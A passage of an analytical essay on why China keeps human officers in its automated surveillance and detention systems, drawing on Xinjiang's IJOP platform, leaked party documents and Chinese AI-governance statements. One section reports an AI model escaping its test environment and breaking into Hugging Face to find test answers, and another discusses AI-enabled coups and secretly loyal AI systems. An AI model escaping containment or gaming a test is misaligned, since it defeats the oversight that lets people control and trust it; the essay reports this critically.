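The work could also make officials complicit. An official who has sent neighbours to a camp has reason to fear a change of government, since the neighbours could name him. Opponents of the regime would be slow to trust him, and he may come to believe in the policy to avoid thinking badly of himself. Software could select the same neighbours for detention, but superiors would then learn nothing about the official, and he would not be complicit.

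The loyalty view can even explain work that looks pointless. When the Xinjiang platform sent an officer to look for someone already in detention, superiors learned nothing new about the detainee, but they could see whether the officer had gone. Badly connected databases are a simpler explanation, and no published document describes such tasks as tests.

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the system monitors enforcers, much as a delivery company monitors its drivers. The second is that superiors use enforcement work to test loyalty, treating poor performance as a sign of what an official believes. The third is that the authorities keep people in the work to test their loyalty, even where a machine could replace them. Only the third would explain why China still has human enforcers.

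### What the app recorded about its users

There is strong evidence that officials are monitored. The 2017 version of the IJOP app scored them, attached their location to each report, and let superiors assign tasks and follow their progress. An officer also needed a superior's approval to open a resident's full profile. Human Rights Watch concluded that the app was partly a way to control officials and make sure they carried out repressive orders efficiently. The platform was compiling a large record of both police and residents' movements, though the organisation could not establish what the authorities planned to do with it.

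None of this measures loyalty directly. A GPS reading shows that an officer stood outside a house, but not whether he wanted to be there. A low score might come from disloyalty, laziness, illness or poor phone reception.

An official WeChat post that Human Rights Watch quoted in 2018 describes a campaign against "two-faced" officials, a Mao-era term that the party revived for members it suspects of secretly opposing it. According to the post, the political-legal authorities and the police used IJOP to "again analyze and study" the officials, who were then sent to the county's training centre for political education. At least one county had therefore used the platform to help decide which officials were disloyal.

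The quoted passage does not specify which data the police used. If they looked at how the officials had handled alerts, the enforcement work had served as a loyalty test. If they looked at phone calls, journeys and religious habits, as they did for everyone else, they could have judged the officials equally well in jobs unrelated to enforcement, such as accounting.

### Questions to ask over dinner

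The visiting campaigns brought officials much closer to the people they reported on. In October 2016 the authorities added the "Becoming Family" campaign to the home visits they had begun in 2014. It required officials to stay regularly in the homes of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, according to Human Rights Watch.

*The "Xinjiang Papers"* (Tobin, 2022) describes a study text that a county in northern Xinjiang sent to its officials in August 2016 for an annual test. It has 100 questions and answers about stability maintenance, including "five must-asks" and "six must-chats" for home visits. Officials had to ask whether anyone in the household, or close to it, planned to emigrate to Kazakhstan. They also had to ask what people thought of the crackdown and had done to help it. The chats included talking about the party's good policies and encouraging love for the motherland.

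When a Uyghur official had to praise the crackdown to a family with a son in a camp, a superior in the room might have noticed any sympathy he showed them. But superiors usually saw only the report, and an official could write that he had asked every question and heard nothing suspicious. Home stays therefore look better suited to making officials complicit than to finding out what they believed.

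The written test had a similar weakness, because a secret opponent with a good memory could pass it. One answer that officials had to memorise lists five groups as targets of "de-extremification", among them imams, people who had been abroad and "two-faced" officials, so officials were learning that they could be targets too. Tobin thinks that officials could not realistically remember so many rules, and that the fear of breaking one encouraged them to detain people without much thought.

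The danger to minority officials was fairly new. Radio Free Asia's *Authorities Detain Uyghur Editor-in-Chief, Directors of Xinjiang Daily Newspaper* reports that the authorities had generally left the families of Uyghur police and public servants alone in earlier crackdowns. Under Chen Quanguo, even Uyghurs who worked for the state risked arrest. Tobin reports that one Uyghur policeman died during an interrogation that began because his daughter had visited Norway. His superiors apparently doubted him because of his family, and nothing in the account suggests he had been lenient at work.

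### A test with too heavy a penalty

A former detainee told Tobin in 2022 about asking staff at a pre-trial detention centre to remove the handcuffs, once it was clear that the detainee posed no danger. The staff answered that they would then have to handcuff themselves for neglecting their duty. Their answer shows that they were afraid, but they might have given it whether they supported the policy or hated it.

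A loyalty test can't separate loyal officials from disloyal ones if the penalty for failing it is frightening enough to make both groups behave alike.

Suppose that 10 of a county's 100 officials secretly oppose the detentions. If refusing costs them only a bonus, perhaps 6 of the 10 refuse. Once superiors remove those 6, 4 of the remaining 94 officials, or about 4 percent, are secret opponents. If refusing means detention, perhaps only 1 refuses. The other 99 officials all obey, but 9 of them, or about 9 percent, are secret opponents, which is almost the same proportion as before the test.

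A ruler should therefore keep the penalty fairly mild if he wants to identify his opponents, but make it severe if he mainly wants his orders carried out and can accept not knowing what his officials think. Xinjiang's authorities chose severe penalties, which suggests that they cared more about obedience than about finding out who was loyal, although they may not have reasoned this way.

Rewards would also have made the results of a loyalty test harder to interpret. According to the study text, regional rules offered between 200,000 and 5 million yuan for uncovering terrorist acts or plans. Someone who reported a neighbour may have acted out of loyalty to the party or for the money.

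Severe penalties do not weaken the argument about complicity, because an official who obeys out of fear has still detained people. But complicity did not keep everyone loyal. Wang Leizhan, a former policeman, testified to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that national policy automatically treated Uyghurs as enemies. Officials can also resent a regime for what it made them do.

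### The county secretary who released 7,000 people

The best-known official to fail in this campaign was Wang Yongzhi, who became party secretary of Yarkand, a county in southern Xinjiang, in January 2015. He released more than 7,000 of the county's 20,000 detainees, as Quartz reported in 2019 from the Xinjiang Papers, internal party documents leaked to the *New York Times*. In a confession among the documents, Wang said he feared that detaining so many people would "knowingly fan conflict and deepen resentment", according to NDTV. He also had to deliver economic growth, which is hard with much of the workforce in camps.

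The party investigated Wang from 2017 to 2018 and then expelled him. *Xinjiang official removed, expelled* (Cao, 2018) gives the public version, which is that he took and paid bribes, formed cliques and went against the central leadership's plan for Xinjiang. The announcement called him a typical example of duplicity, but Cao's account of it does not mention detainees.

Officials in Xinjiang received a fuller explanation. Tobin writes that an internal document criticised Wang for missing targets and failing to "round up all those who should be rounded up". By April 2018 the party committee of the region's agriculture department was studying it. Study materials on his punishment circulated in June and were online by December. The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China’s abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* (2019) says his signed confession, probably coerced, also went to officials across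 the region.

Wang's confession was coerced, so it is poor evidence of why he released people, but his superiors' decision to distribute it shows much more reliably what they wanted other officials to learn. They wanted even an agriculture official to know that letting detainees go counted as betraying the party, not as a mistake or a difference of opinion.

This supports the claim that superiors judged officials' loyalty by how they carried out repression, but it does not show that they had set Wang a test. They wanted the people detained, he let thousands of them go, and they punished him. The bribery charges may also be true and may have started the investigation, since the party often investigates officials for corruption and disloyalty together.

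Wang may not have been disloyal in the ordinary sense. If his confession reflects his real views, he thought the detentions would cause trouble for the party. The leadership treated that judgement as duplicity, which discouraged other county secretaries from telling it when a policy was going wrong.

Lower-ranking officials in Yarkand had similar experiences. In July 2014 security forces fired on protesters there, and at least 96 people died in the violence, according to state media. Exile groups put the number as high as 2,000. A local justice official told Radio Free Asia that about 300 officials and police who "were nice to the people" involved were later deemed two-faced (*Former Uyghur official confirmed serving jail sentence for 'two-faced' actions*). One of them, a Uyghur named Sayit, is serving 20 years.

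In these cases the authorities judged officials' loyalty in hindsight, partly by how kindly the officials had treated people. They also arrested Sayit partly for having worn a traditional Uyghur shirt while in office. Leaving the job did not guarantee safety either. Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Authorities Detained Uyghur Official Who Quit Due to Injury* describes the detention of a man who had given up his post after being hurt in the 2014 violence.

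### What Beijing wants to see

Most of this evidence comes from Xinjiang in the late 2010s. *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND published on 30 November, covers the whole country. It examines what Chinese security officials hope to achieve by building AI into their work. Rinaldi and Mei find that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. They call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". AI platforms are partly meant to give the central leadership a better view of what is happening, though Rinaldi and Mei warn that the platforms may also create new weaknesses.

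Greitens's theory suggests why a leader might prefer a workaround to merging the agencies. A merger would make them easier to direct, but would also create a single organisation strong enough to threaten him. A platform that draws on all of them could give him more information while leaving them divided.

The study strengthens the claim that the software helps superiors monitor their subordinates, and extends it beyond Xinjiang. But it doesn't explain why China keeps human enforcers as well as the software. It describes a divided workforce as a problem for the leadership to work around. If the leadership kept enforcers to test their loyalty, at least some officials would probably describe the workforce as useful for that purpose.

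Better visibility also depends on honest reporting. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that Beijing judges local officials on stability, which gives them strong reasons to manipulate the figures that measure their compliance. An excellent score may therefore reflect either loyalty or skill at manipulating the figures.

The party can also check on its officials without sending them to people's homes. *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026) introduces a Chinese scholar's article about how the bodies that investigate officials can use AI to fight corruption. An audit of bank accounts, property and contracts won't show whether an official would obey an order to detain a neighbour, but it can cover every official, including the many who aren't involved in policing.

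The evidence firmly establishes that Xinjiang's system monitored enforcers, and similar monitoring is likely elsewhere. It also shows that Xinjiang's authorities sometimes treated leniency as disloyalty, mostly when reviewing an official's past conduct. It does not show that they kept people in the work to test them. The visits began before IJOP existed, so the authorities can't have introduced them to keep people involved in the platform's decisions.

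A system designed to test loyalty might send out some false alerts to see which officers reported honestly. The app's code contains sample missions, but the developers almost certainly left these behind, since one concerns a suspect called Zhang San, a Chinese placeholder name like John Smith. The samples can't show whether any of the real alerts were planted.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

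A ruler who doubts his enforcers could stop relying on them instead of testing them. Testing is slow, some enforcers will deceive him, and the test gives them a chance to disobey. In Yarkand, more than a third of the county's detainees went free, at least for a time, because a person was in charge of the detentions. A program that followed the regional targets would have kept them locked up.

China's leaders had faced a more dangerous refusal in 1989. When students and other protesters filled central Beijing that May, the leadership ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, to send his troops into the city to enforce martial law. He refused, and a military court later tried him in secret. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) gives the trial date as 17 March 1990 and the charge as disobeying a martial law order.

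A six-hour video of the trial appeared online in November 2025. In it, Xu says the students were mixed in with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). He attributed his refusal to conscience and professional judgement.

Xu's refusal surprised Deng Xiaoping and other leaders, because the 38th was one of the army's best units, but it did not stop the operation. The leadership found enough other soldiers who would obey. NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts that the army entered Beijing about two weeks after martial law was declared and opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June.

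*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a general argument about this kind of dependence. People who want to seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group could take control without persuading them. The argument is mainly about coups, but it also applies to a ruler already in power, because each enforcer he replaces is one fewer person who can refuse. Xu's case shows that one person's refusal has little effect, but a ruler has to worry that many people might one day refuse.

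China's army shows signs of this thinking. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals. That left only one of the six men Xi had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that both the purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders. In Lim's account, Xi hopes that machines will make up for them.

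The army's own newspaper takes a different position. Lim searched its articles for passages stating that a human commander must have the final say over AI-enabled operations, and found them in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew slightly more slowly over the same period, from 967 to 2,513. These keyword counts show what the army is willing to print, and Lim does not treat them as evidence of what its officers think. They do show that a leadership can distrust its commanders, buy AI and still publicly insist on keeping people in charge.

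Defenders of the loyalty view can answer the objection by pointing out that the leadership learned it could not count on Xu only when it urgently needed his troops. If generals and county secretaries regularly have to carry out smaller acts of repression, their superiors may find the unwilling ones before a crisis. Using machines for this work instead would remove the danger that these people refuse, but the party would still need them to run counties and command armies, and it would know less about their loyalty.

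Automation also shifts the problem of loyalty to the people who control the machines. Cowhig notes that the effect of automated oversight depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal behaviour. At Landasoft, where fixing one bug could free hundreds of people, an engineer who secretly wanted to release detainees might have freed far more of them by changing their classification than a visiting official could have. Davidson and his co-authors note that developers could build AI systems that seem to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI might therefore face the same uncertainty, with fewer people able to warn him.

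This answer has some force, but Wang's case weakens it. Xinjiang had spread the work across a huge number of people, and Wang, a county secretary, could still release 7,000 detainees. Employing thousands of junior enforcers did not protect the party from a disloyal superior. A small group of engineers would at least be easier to watch than 200,000 visiting officials.

Loyalty testing also explains why the party keeps senior officials much better than it explains why it keeps junior ones. The party has to trust its generals and county secretaries with many things besides repression, so it gains a lot from learning early which of them might refuse an order. It gains much less from testing an auxiliary at a checkpoint, who commands nobody and is easy to replace. But most of the people who act on alerts are much closer in rank to the auxiliary than to the general. If testing loyalty were the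 main reason for keeping people, the party could automate most junior work and go on testing the few thousand officials whose disloyalty could seriously harm it.

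## The view that people remain as a deliberate check on automated coercion

A party that distrusts its officials also has reason to distrust software and the engineers who run it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI must "always remain under human control", as Xinhua reported in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). If China's leaders apply that principle to their own police, they keep people between an alert and a detention so that someone can stop the detention.

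### Protecting the citizen or protecting the ruler

A wrong setting in a program harms more people than an officer who misreads a file, because the program applies it to everyone who matches until somebody notices. In Zhengzhou, five officials used a list of bank customers to restrict 1,317 people with red health codes. If a health worker had needed to confirm each code, someone would probably have asked why healthy people in other provinces were in quarantine.

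A hacker or a disloyal engineer could do more damage than those five. Anyone who took over a fully automated platform could turn it on the leadership's own supporters. If the platform only sent alerts, the intruder would still need officers to act on them, and some of those officers might call their bureau first. China already employs the officers, so this protection costs very little extra. This is the best argument for the view, and it holds even if the leadership doesn't care about the rights of the people flagged.

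It matters, then, whom a check is meant to protect. A citizen's check stops the state from harming people who have done nothing wrong, including people whom officials would like to harm. A ruler's check stops the software from doing things the leadership does not want. The two often call for different decisions:

| What the software does | Should a citizen's check stop it? | Should a ruler's check stop it? |
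|---|---|---|
| Flags a harmless shopkeeper by mistake | Yes | Only if detaining him would cause trouble or waste police time |
| Flags a peaceful petitioner whom officials want to silence | Yes | No |
| Flags a loyal police chief because a hacker added his name | Yes | Yes |
| Fails to flag a protest organiser because a hacker deleted his name | No | Yes |

If a hacker deletes an organiser's name from the system, the software produces no alert about that person, so people reviewing alerts cannot catch the deletion. A ruler worried about such sabotage needs people who gather information separately from the software, such as an informant who mentions the organiser anyway. Fear of hacking is therefore a reason to keep people collecting data, though they do this before the software has produced anything for a person to approve.

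A check that serves citizens usually lets the person affected start a review, hear the reasons and appeal to someone outside the police. A check that serves a ruler needs records of who did what, approval from a trusted superior and a way to switch the system off, but it can work without any of those protections for the person affected.

### Official warnings about uncontrolled AI

In July 2026 an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to its test. In August the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, told the public in *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026) that the model had carried out tens of thousands of operations without human instructions. It warned that the consequences would be unthinkable if such behaviour spread to government,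 finance or energy.

The ministry advised people who use AI tools not to type identity numbers into unfamiliar foreign products or give an AI program full control of a device. It also advised government staff to keep secret files off the internet. It did not discuss software that the police use.

The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and could develop goals that people did not intend, possibly threatening human survival. The essay is about international governance, and its examples include faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons, but not policing. It also proposes building AI into monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response so that regulators can keep up, which would mean more automation in government.

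The state security minister, Chen Yixin, came closer to the subject in a September essay for *China Cyberspace*, a magazine on internet policy (Caixin, *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, 2026). The fifth of the six risks he lists concerns "social governance", the broad official field that includes grid management. He warned that opaque algorithms and poisoned data could amplify existing prejudice, and that automated decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible (金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, 2026).

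A security chief thus acknowledged dangers that apply directly to risk scores. But the risk he put first was hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours, and the summary of his fifth risk contains no call for a person to approve each decision. His concern about responsibility also fits the blame view at least as well as this one.

呼娜英, who helps lead safety work at a state research institute, made the most specific proposal. Her article, *AI越界警示* (2026), recommends human confirmation and outside verification whenever an AI agent operates on money, important data or production equipment. Her list does not include decisions to question or detain people, possibly because she was writing about agents that exceed their permissions on computer systems. 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, likewise asks companies for clear limits on what agents may decide.

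A system can also be under "human control" with very little human review of individual cases. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS at Tsinghua University, finds no established Chinese definition of AI "loss of control", which writers generally treat as the opposite of control. On that understanding, a platform that detained thousands of people on settings chosen by a party committee could count as under human control even if nobody had read a single file. Xi's principle requires software to follow the leadership's instructions, but it does not obviously require an officer who can disagree with the software's output.

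Meanwhile, the State Council's "AI+" plan promotes AI for public safety and law enforcement, among other uses, according to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026).

### Whom the rules bind

Xi's wording predates the OpenAI incident. In 2021 a government expert committee issued ethical norms that require AI to stay "always under human control" and people to be able to halt a system at any time. The norms cover anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, which would include the police. They set no penalties, though, and a person who believes the police have broken them has nowhere to complain.

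Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, comes closest among these texts to giving citizens a check on automated decisions. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made "solely" by automated means. The law binds companies and, in principle, state bodies. But state bodies need not tell people how their data is used when telling them would obstruct official duties, and people are unlikely to challenge a risk score they don't know about.

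The word "solely" could also let an agency argue that Article 24 no longer applies once an official has clicked "approve", however little the official knew about the case. The law may therefore give agencies a reason to keep a person in the process without giving that person any real work. People stopped at checkpoints in Xinjiang also seem unlikely to invoke their right of refusal to an officer who is holding their identity card.

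The Supreme People's Court set a firmer rule for judges in its December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. Under the opinion, AI "must not replace judges" however advanced it becomes, its output is only for reference, and the judge remains responsible. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that the court also wanted AI in a growing range of judicial work and told every court to have a competent system by 2025. The opinion binds courts, but Chinese police can impose short administrative detention without going to a judge, so many of the decisions that follow an alert fall outside it.

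Prosecutors are beginning to write their own rules on AI. In 2026 the Hubei provincial procuratorate, which prosecutes crimes in the province, issued guidelines on using AI in criminal cases. 人民网's *湖北：全面规范人工智能辅助刑事办案* (2026) lists the guidelines' four parts as operating principles, permitted uses, management and safeguards.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which experts working under the internet regulator released in September 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It is technical guidance for developers, service providers and users, and creates no offence. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI, as quoted by 邹学庚 (2026) in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, is a general commitment to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen safety supervision. 邹, a law professor, also describes a court opinion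 from September 2026 on disputes over AI, under which judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent a system was when they decide who is at fault. That could help a woman whose face a company has faked, but it is of little use to someone whom the police visit every week because of a score.

The Ministry of Public Security does not appear to have published a similar rule for AI in its own policing, apart from provisions on narrow matters such as the review of automated traffic evidence, though it may have internal rules. The AI measures it publicised in 2026 mostly apply to others rather than to the police. According to 张建林 (2026), in *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？公安部回应*, a ministry official said that police had inspected AI services more than 600 times in the first half of the year and had taken enforcement action more than 30 times. All of that action was against service providers.

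The ministry can set written limits on officers when it wants to. Its new rules on cybersecurity inspections took effect in October 2026, and Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026) reports that only police at prefecture level or above may organise remote tests for weaknesses in a company's systems. People named in alerts seem to have no comparable published protection from junior officers.

In December the ministry's cybersecurity bureau told companies that safety rules are worthless in an inspection if the company cannot prove it has carried them out, and may even count as evidence of poor management. 第一财经's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports the bureau's complaint that companies buy safety equipment and never use it. Requiring proof is sensible, and would be just as sensible for police review of alerts. The police would then have to show when reviewers had refused an alert and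 what happened next.

### Hong Kong's promise of human review

Hong Kong's police have made the clearest public promise of human review. On 16 November 2026 they switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a network of more than 10,000 cameras that the government plans to expand to 60,000 by 2028. Two days later the force told the party-owned *Global Times* that people would review whatever the system flagged and that officers would use other investigative methods before deciding what to do (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

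Only a small number of trained officers may use the facial recognition, and they need a supervisor's approval each time. The system logs every search for later review. The police keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180.

Under these rules, human review, combined with other inquiries, should catch some cases where the software confuses two faces. Approval and logging mainly restrain officers who might misuse a search, for example to find out where a former partner has been. Both could protect residents. But in this account, everyone who approves, reviews or audits a search seems to work for the police, and the force lists national security among the network's purposes. Checking a match for accuracy would not protect an activist whom the software had identified correctly.

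Hong Kong has its own legal system, courts and privacy law, so the promise is not evidence of what police do in Shanghai or Urumqi. The force also made the promise only two days after the facial recognition began running, too soon for anyone to know how often reviewers would reject a match.

### When a prosecutor disagrees with the software

To be a real check, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case, information that the software did not supply, and safety from punishment for saying no. ASPI's research on courts and prosecutors is the best recent evidence on all three, though ASPI cautions that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate what these systems can do.

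Shanghai has gone furthest. In 2017 the central political-legal commission told the city to develop a system for criminal cases, and the resulting 206 System came into use in 2019. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, and checks whether the evidence is complete. It can also advise on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is to society. Two academics whom the authorities allowed to study the system found that decisions on measures such as detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

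Defendants learned the system's final recommendation, but prosecutors did not tell them what data or model had produced it, or how accurate it was. A defence lawyer can still argue that the client is not dangerous, but cannot show that the system gave too much weight to a bad credit record.

Shanghai's prosecutors have since added large language models. Ryan and colleagues think these probably work alongside the 206 System. If a model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor must explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a superior. The same steps apply if a model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation.

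Requiring prosecutors to give reasons is reasonable in itself and could expose one who had taken a bribe. However, both examples involve leniency. If prosecutors can accept a harsh recommendation without writing anything, a busy one has a reason to accept it. The form also has the software check the person, which is the reverse of what the deliberate-check view describes.

Police in Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, use one program to patrol incident records around the clock and warn of risks in how officers enforce the law, and another to give case files a preliminary legal review. *浙江嘉善：AI“助手”上岗* (陈嘉伦, 2026), an account from the county police, describes how the second program read a gambling file on more than 30 people in eight minutes and produced nine comments. Liu Xiaoming, an officer in the bureau's legal unit, did the human review "very soon" afterwards.

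The account leaves out the key figure, which is how long Liu's review takes. He does make a good point in the system's favour, which is that legal reviewers can now find mistakes while there is still time to correct them, rather than after the case is over. That helps suspects as well as police. But the bureau also boasts that its fastest case took less than eight hours from the first coercive measure to the end of the trial, too little time for a defence lawyer to do much.

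Anhui province similarly reports that its system for thefts, assaults and driving offences cut prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70 percent. Review has probably improved if prosecutors spend the hours saved on difficult cases, but if they take on more cases instead, each one gets less human attention than before.

Shenzhen's system for judges is better evidence that some officials want people to decide. The judge has to review, confirm or choose at each stage before the software will help draft the judgment, and the draft follows the judge's decision. A judge who must choose before seeing a draft is less likely to be swayed by it. The software still has some influence, because it also flags points as doubtful. When Shenzhen announced the system in 2024, it covered only civil and commercial cases, where the state is usually not trying to imprison anyone.

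Ryan and colleagues conclude that meaningful human oversight is "structurally impossible" in Chinese criminal justice because the party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. They cite the Supreme People's Procuratorate's figure of just 418 acquittals in 2024. Their conclusion is persuasive for political cases, in which a judge who refused to convict would be defying the party that controls his career. It is too sweeping for ordinary crimes such as motorcycle theft, where a prosecutor can notice that the software has matched the wrong man and drop the case without challenging the party. They also base their argument on how the institutions are arranged and did not observe reviewers at work.

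### Saying no in a political case

The rules barely apply to stability maintenance, which is the hardest test of this view. The court opinion does not cover a decision to put someone on a watch list or send a team to his home. Article 24 might formally cover such decisions, but the person concerned may never learn that software contributed to them. None of the official warnings about uncontrolled AI discusses how police use risk scores on petitioners or Uyghurs.

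Events in Xinjiang in the late 2010s also count against the idea that human enforcers remain as a check to protect citizens. Police had orders to follow IJOP without question even though, as Ryan and colleagues note, its early versions made mistakes. Wang Yongzhi, a county secretary, acted roughly as such a check would when he released more than 7,000 detainees, and the party expelled him.

There is better evidence that some people wanted a check that serves the ruler. The police researcher who described Jiashi's data platform in 2016 expected officers to clear a farmer who had an innocent reason for buying extra fertiliser, and the electricity form in the IJOP app let officers clear people in much the same way. A ruler has good reason to want this because investigating harmless people takes police time away from real threats.

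But the orders to trust the computer undermined this check too. Officers who obey every alert will also obey one that a hacker has planted. They can protect the leadership from hijacked software only if they are free to question alerts, but some officers will use that freedom to spare people the leadership wants detained. The authorities in Xinjiang seem to have considered such leniency the greater danger.

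The supplier could make corrections instead, as Landasoft's engineers did when they fixed the bug that had kept hundreds of people classed as high-risk. But if a disloyal engineer had introduced that bug on purpose, the leadership would have been relying on the engineer's colleagues to find it.

A ruler who wanted people to act as a check on automated coercion would probably keep different people from the ones China has. A small team outside the police and the supplier could compare samples of alerts with independent records, with the power to shut the platform down. It would need reports from officers in the field, but far fewer than China's enforcers now produce. Evidence of such a team in Xinjiang, or of an officer whose superiors praised him or her for rejecting a bad alert, would greatly strengthen the view that people are there as a check. So would a decision to keep human approval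 of detentions after tests had shown that the software made fewer mistakes than people.

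## How often enforcers overrule the system

An officer who carefully checks the software's alerts should release a good share of the people it flags. In the hypothetical region of a million people, such an officer would have released 99 of every 100. An officer who is there to take the blame or prove his loyalty can confirm every alert and still serve his purpose. The confirmation rate, the share of checked alerts that end in the coercive measure the system indicated, therefore helps distinguish these explanations. A leaked party document comes close to giving this rate for southern Xinjiang in June 2017.

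### 24,412 names in a week

*"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) is one of the China Cables, a set of classified papers that ICIJ published in November 2019. The party command that ran the crackdown in Xinjiang issued it on 25 June 2017. Over the previous seven days, IJOP had sent the authorities in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Local enforcers carried out "verification and handling work" and reported the results within the same week.

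| Result | People | Share of everyone flagged | Share without the 5,508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (camps) | 15,683 | 64% | 83% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% | 4% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% | 11% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% | – |
| No result given | 419 | 2% | 2% |

The authorities interned or detained 16,389 people, or 67 percent of everyone flagged. The share rises to 87 percent excluding the 5,508 people they could not detain for the time being, and to 98 percent when it also includes people put under surveillance, which is coercive too. Enforcers may have cleared the remaining 419 people or may not have reported on them yet.

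The published English translation contains some small errors. Its prefecture totals add up to 24,612, which would leave 619 people without a result instead of 419. Even if enforcers cleared all 619, that would be fewer than 3 percent of those flagged. In Kashgar, which received two-thirds of the names, the numbers of people in camps, under surveillance and "temporarily unable to be detained" add up to exactly the 16,354 flagged, so no one there could have been cleared.

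The prefectures differed widely in how harshly they responded. Enforcers interned or detained 92 percent of those flagged in Hotan, 68 percent in Kashgar, 58 percent in Aksu and 32 percent in Kizilsu. The gap remains when people who could not be detained are excluded, with 99 percent in Hotan and about 46 percent in Kizilsu. Local authorities probably had some choice, although IJOP may have flagged different kinds of people in each prefecture and some prefectures may have had less room in their camps. The choice seems to have been mostly between a camp and surveillance, and much less about whether to act at all.

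The bulletin's week also fell in the busiest part of the campaign. In *The Karakax List*, Zenz (2020) studied a leaked file on detainees from a county in Hotan and found that 44 percent of those with a recorded date had entered a camp between April and June 2017. He thinks that week is unlikely to represent later periods.

### The 5,508 people who stayed free

"Temporarily unable to be detained" could describe people officers never found or people they checked and left alone. The confirmation rate would be 67 percent if officers had checked all 5,508 and left them alone, and 87 percent if they had found none of them.

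The bulletin lists six problems that came up during the checks. Most involved finding or identifying people. Some had moved away, some phones were not registered in their users' real names, and some people were using the identity documents of others, including the dead. Another problem was that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The bulletin does not give a number for each problem, so it does not show how many of the 5,508 were officials or students.

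Other instructions in the bulletin suggest that privileged people were treated more leniently. If the check found that an official had broken no rules, he was to settle the matter with his employer and sign a guarantee. A student was to receive "criticism and education guidance", with further action only if there was a real problem. Farmers had no similar option. Enforcers may therefore have overruled the software for some of the 5,508 because of their position, not because of evidence that they were innocent.

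Most of the listed problems concern people whom officers could not trace, and the word "temporarily" implies that the authorities still meant to detain them. So the true rate was probably closer to 87 percent than to 67 percent.

The cases of untraceable people also show that officers were catching mistakes in the data, such as an identity card still in use after its owner's death. The command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officers to pursue them, rather than treating these cases as errors to remove from the system. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, had just learned that enforcers had interned or detained two-thirds of those flagged when he added a handwritten note telling local party secretaries to "increase the intensity of examinations".

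### The denial and the evidence that the papers are real

China's embassy in London told the Guardian that the documents were "pure fabrication and fake news" and denied that any orders for "detention camps" existed, according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*. In the statement as ICIJ quoted it, the embassy did not identify a specific error in the documents.

ICIJ received the papers through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, who had an obvious interest in exposing the camps. James Mulvenon, an expert on authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they "adhere 100%" to the official templates he had seen. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* adds that two people who had seen Zhu's signature before recognised it, and that intelligence sources ICIJ could not name confirmed the papers. Former detainees corroborated the contents.

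The two experts ICIJ names are not neutral observers. Mulvenon worked for a contractor to several US government agencies, and Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. Outsiders cannot assess the unnamed intelligence sources. But the same source in Xinjiang later leaked the detainee file that Zenz studied, and that file is much easier to check. Zenz found 349 of its identity numbers in other government files and in a leaked facial recognition database. For 337 of them, the names and other details also matched. A forger would have needed access to a lot of real personal data. This makes it very unlikely that the bulletin was invented wholesale, though it does not prove that every line is accurate.

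### Why a high rate does not show that the software was right

If officers in the imaginary region had detained 87 percent of the 10,098 people flagged, or nearly 8,800 people, at most 99 of those detained (about 1 percent) would have been attackers. A police chief who looked only at the confirmation rate might still conclude that the program was excellent.

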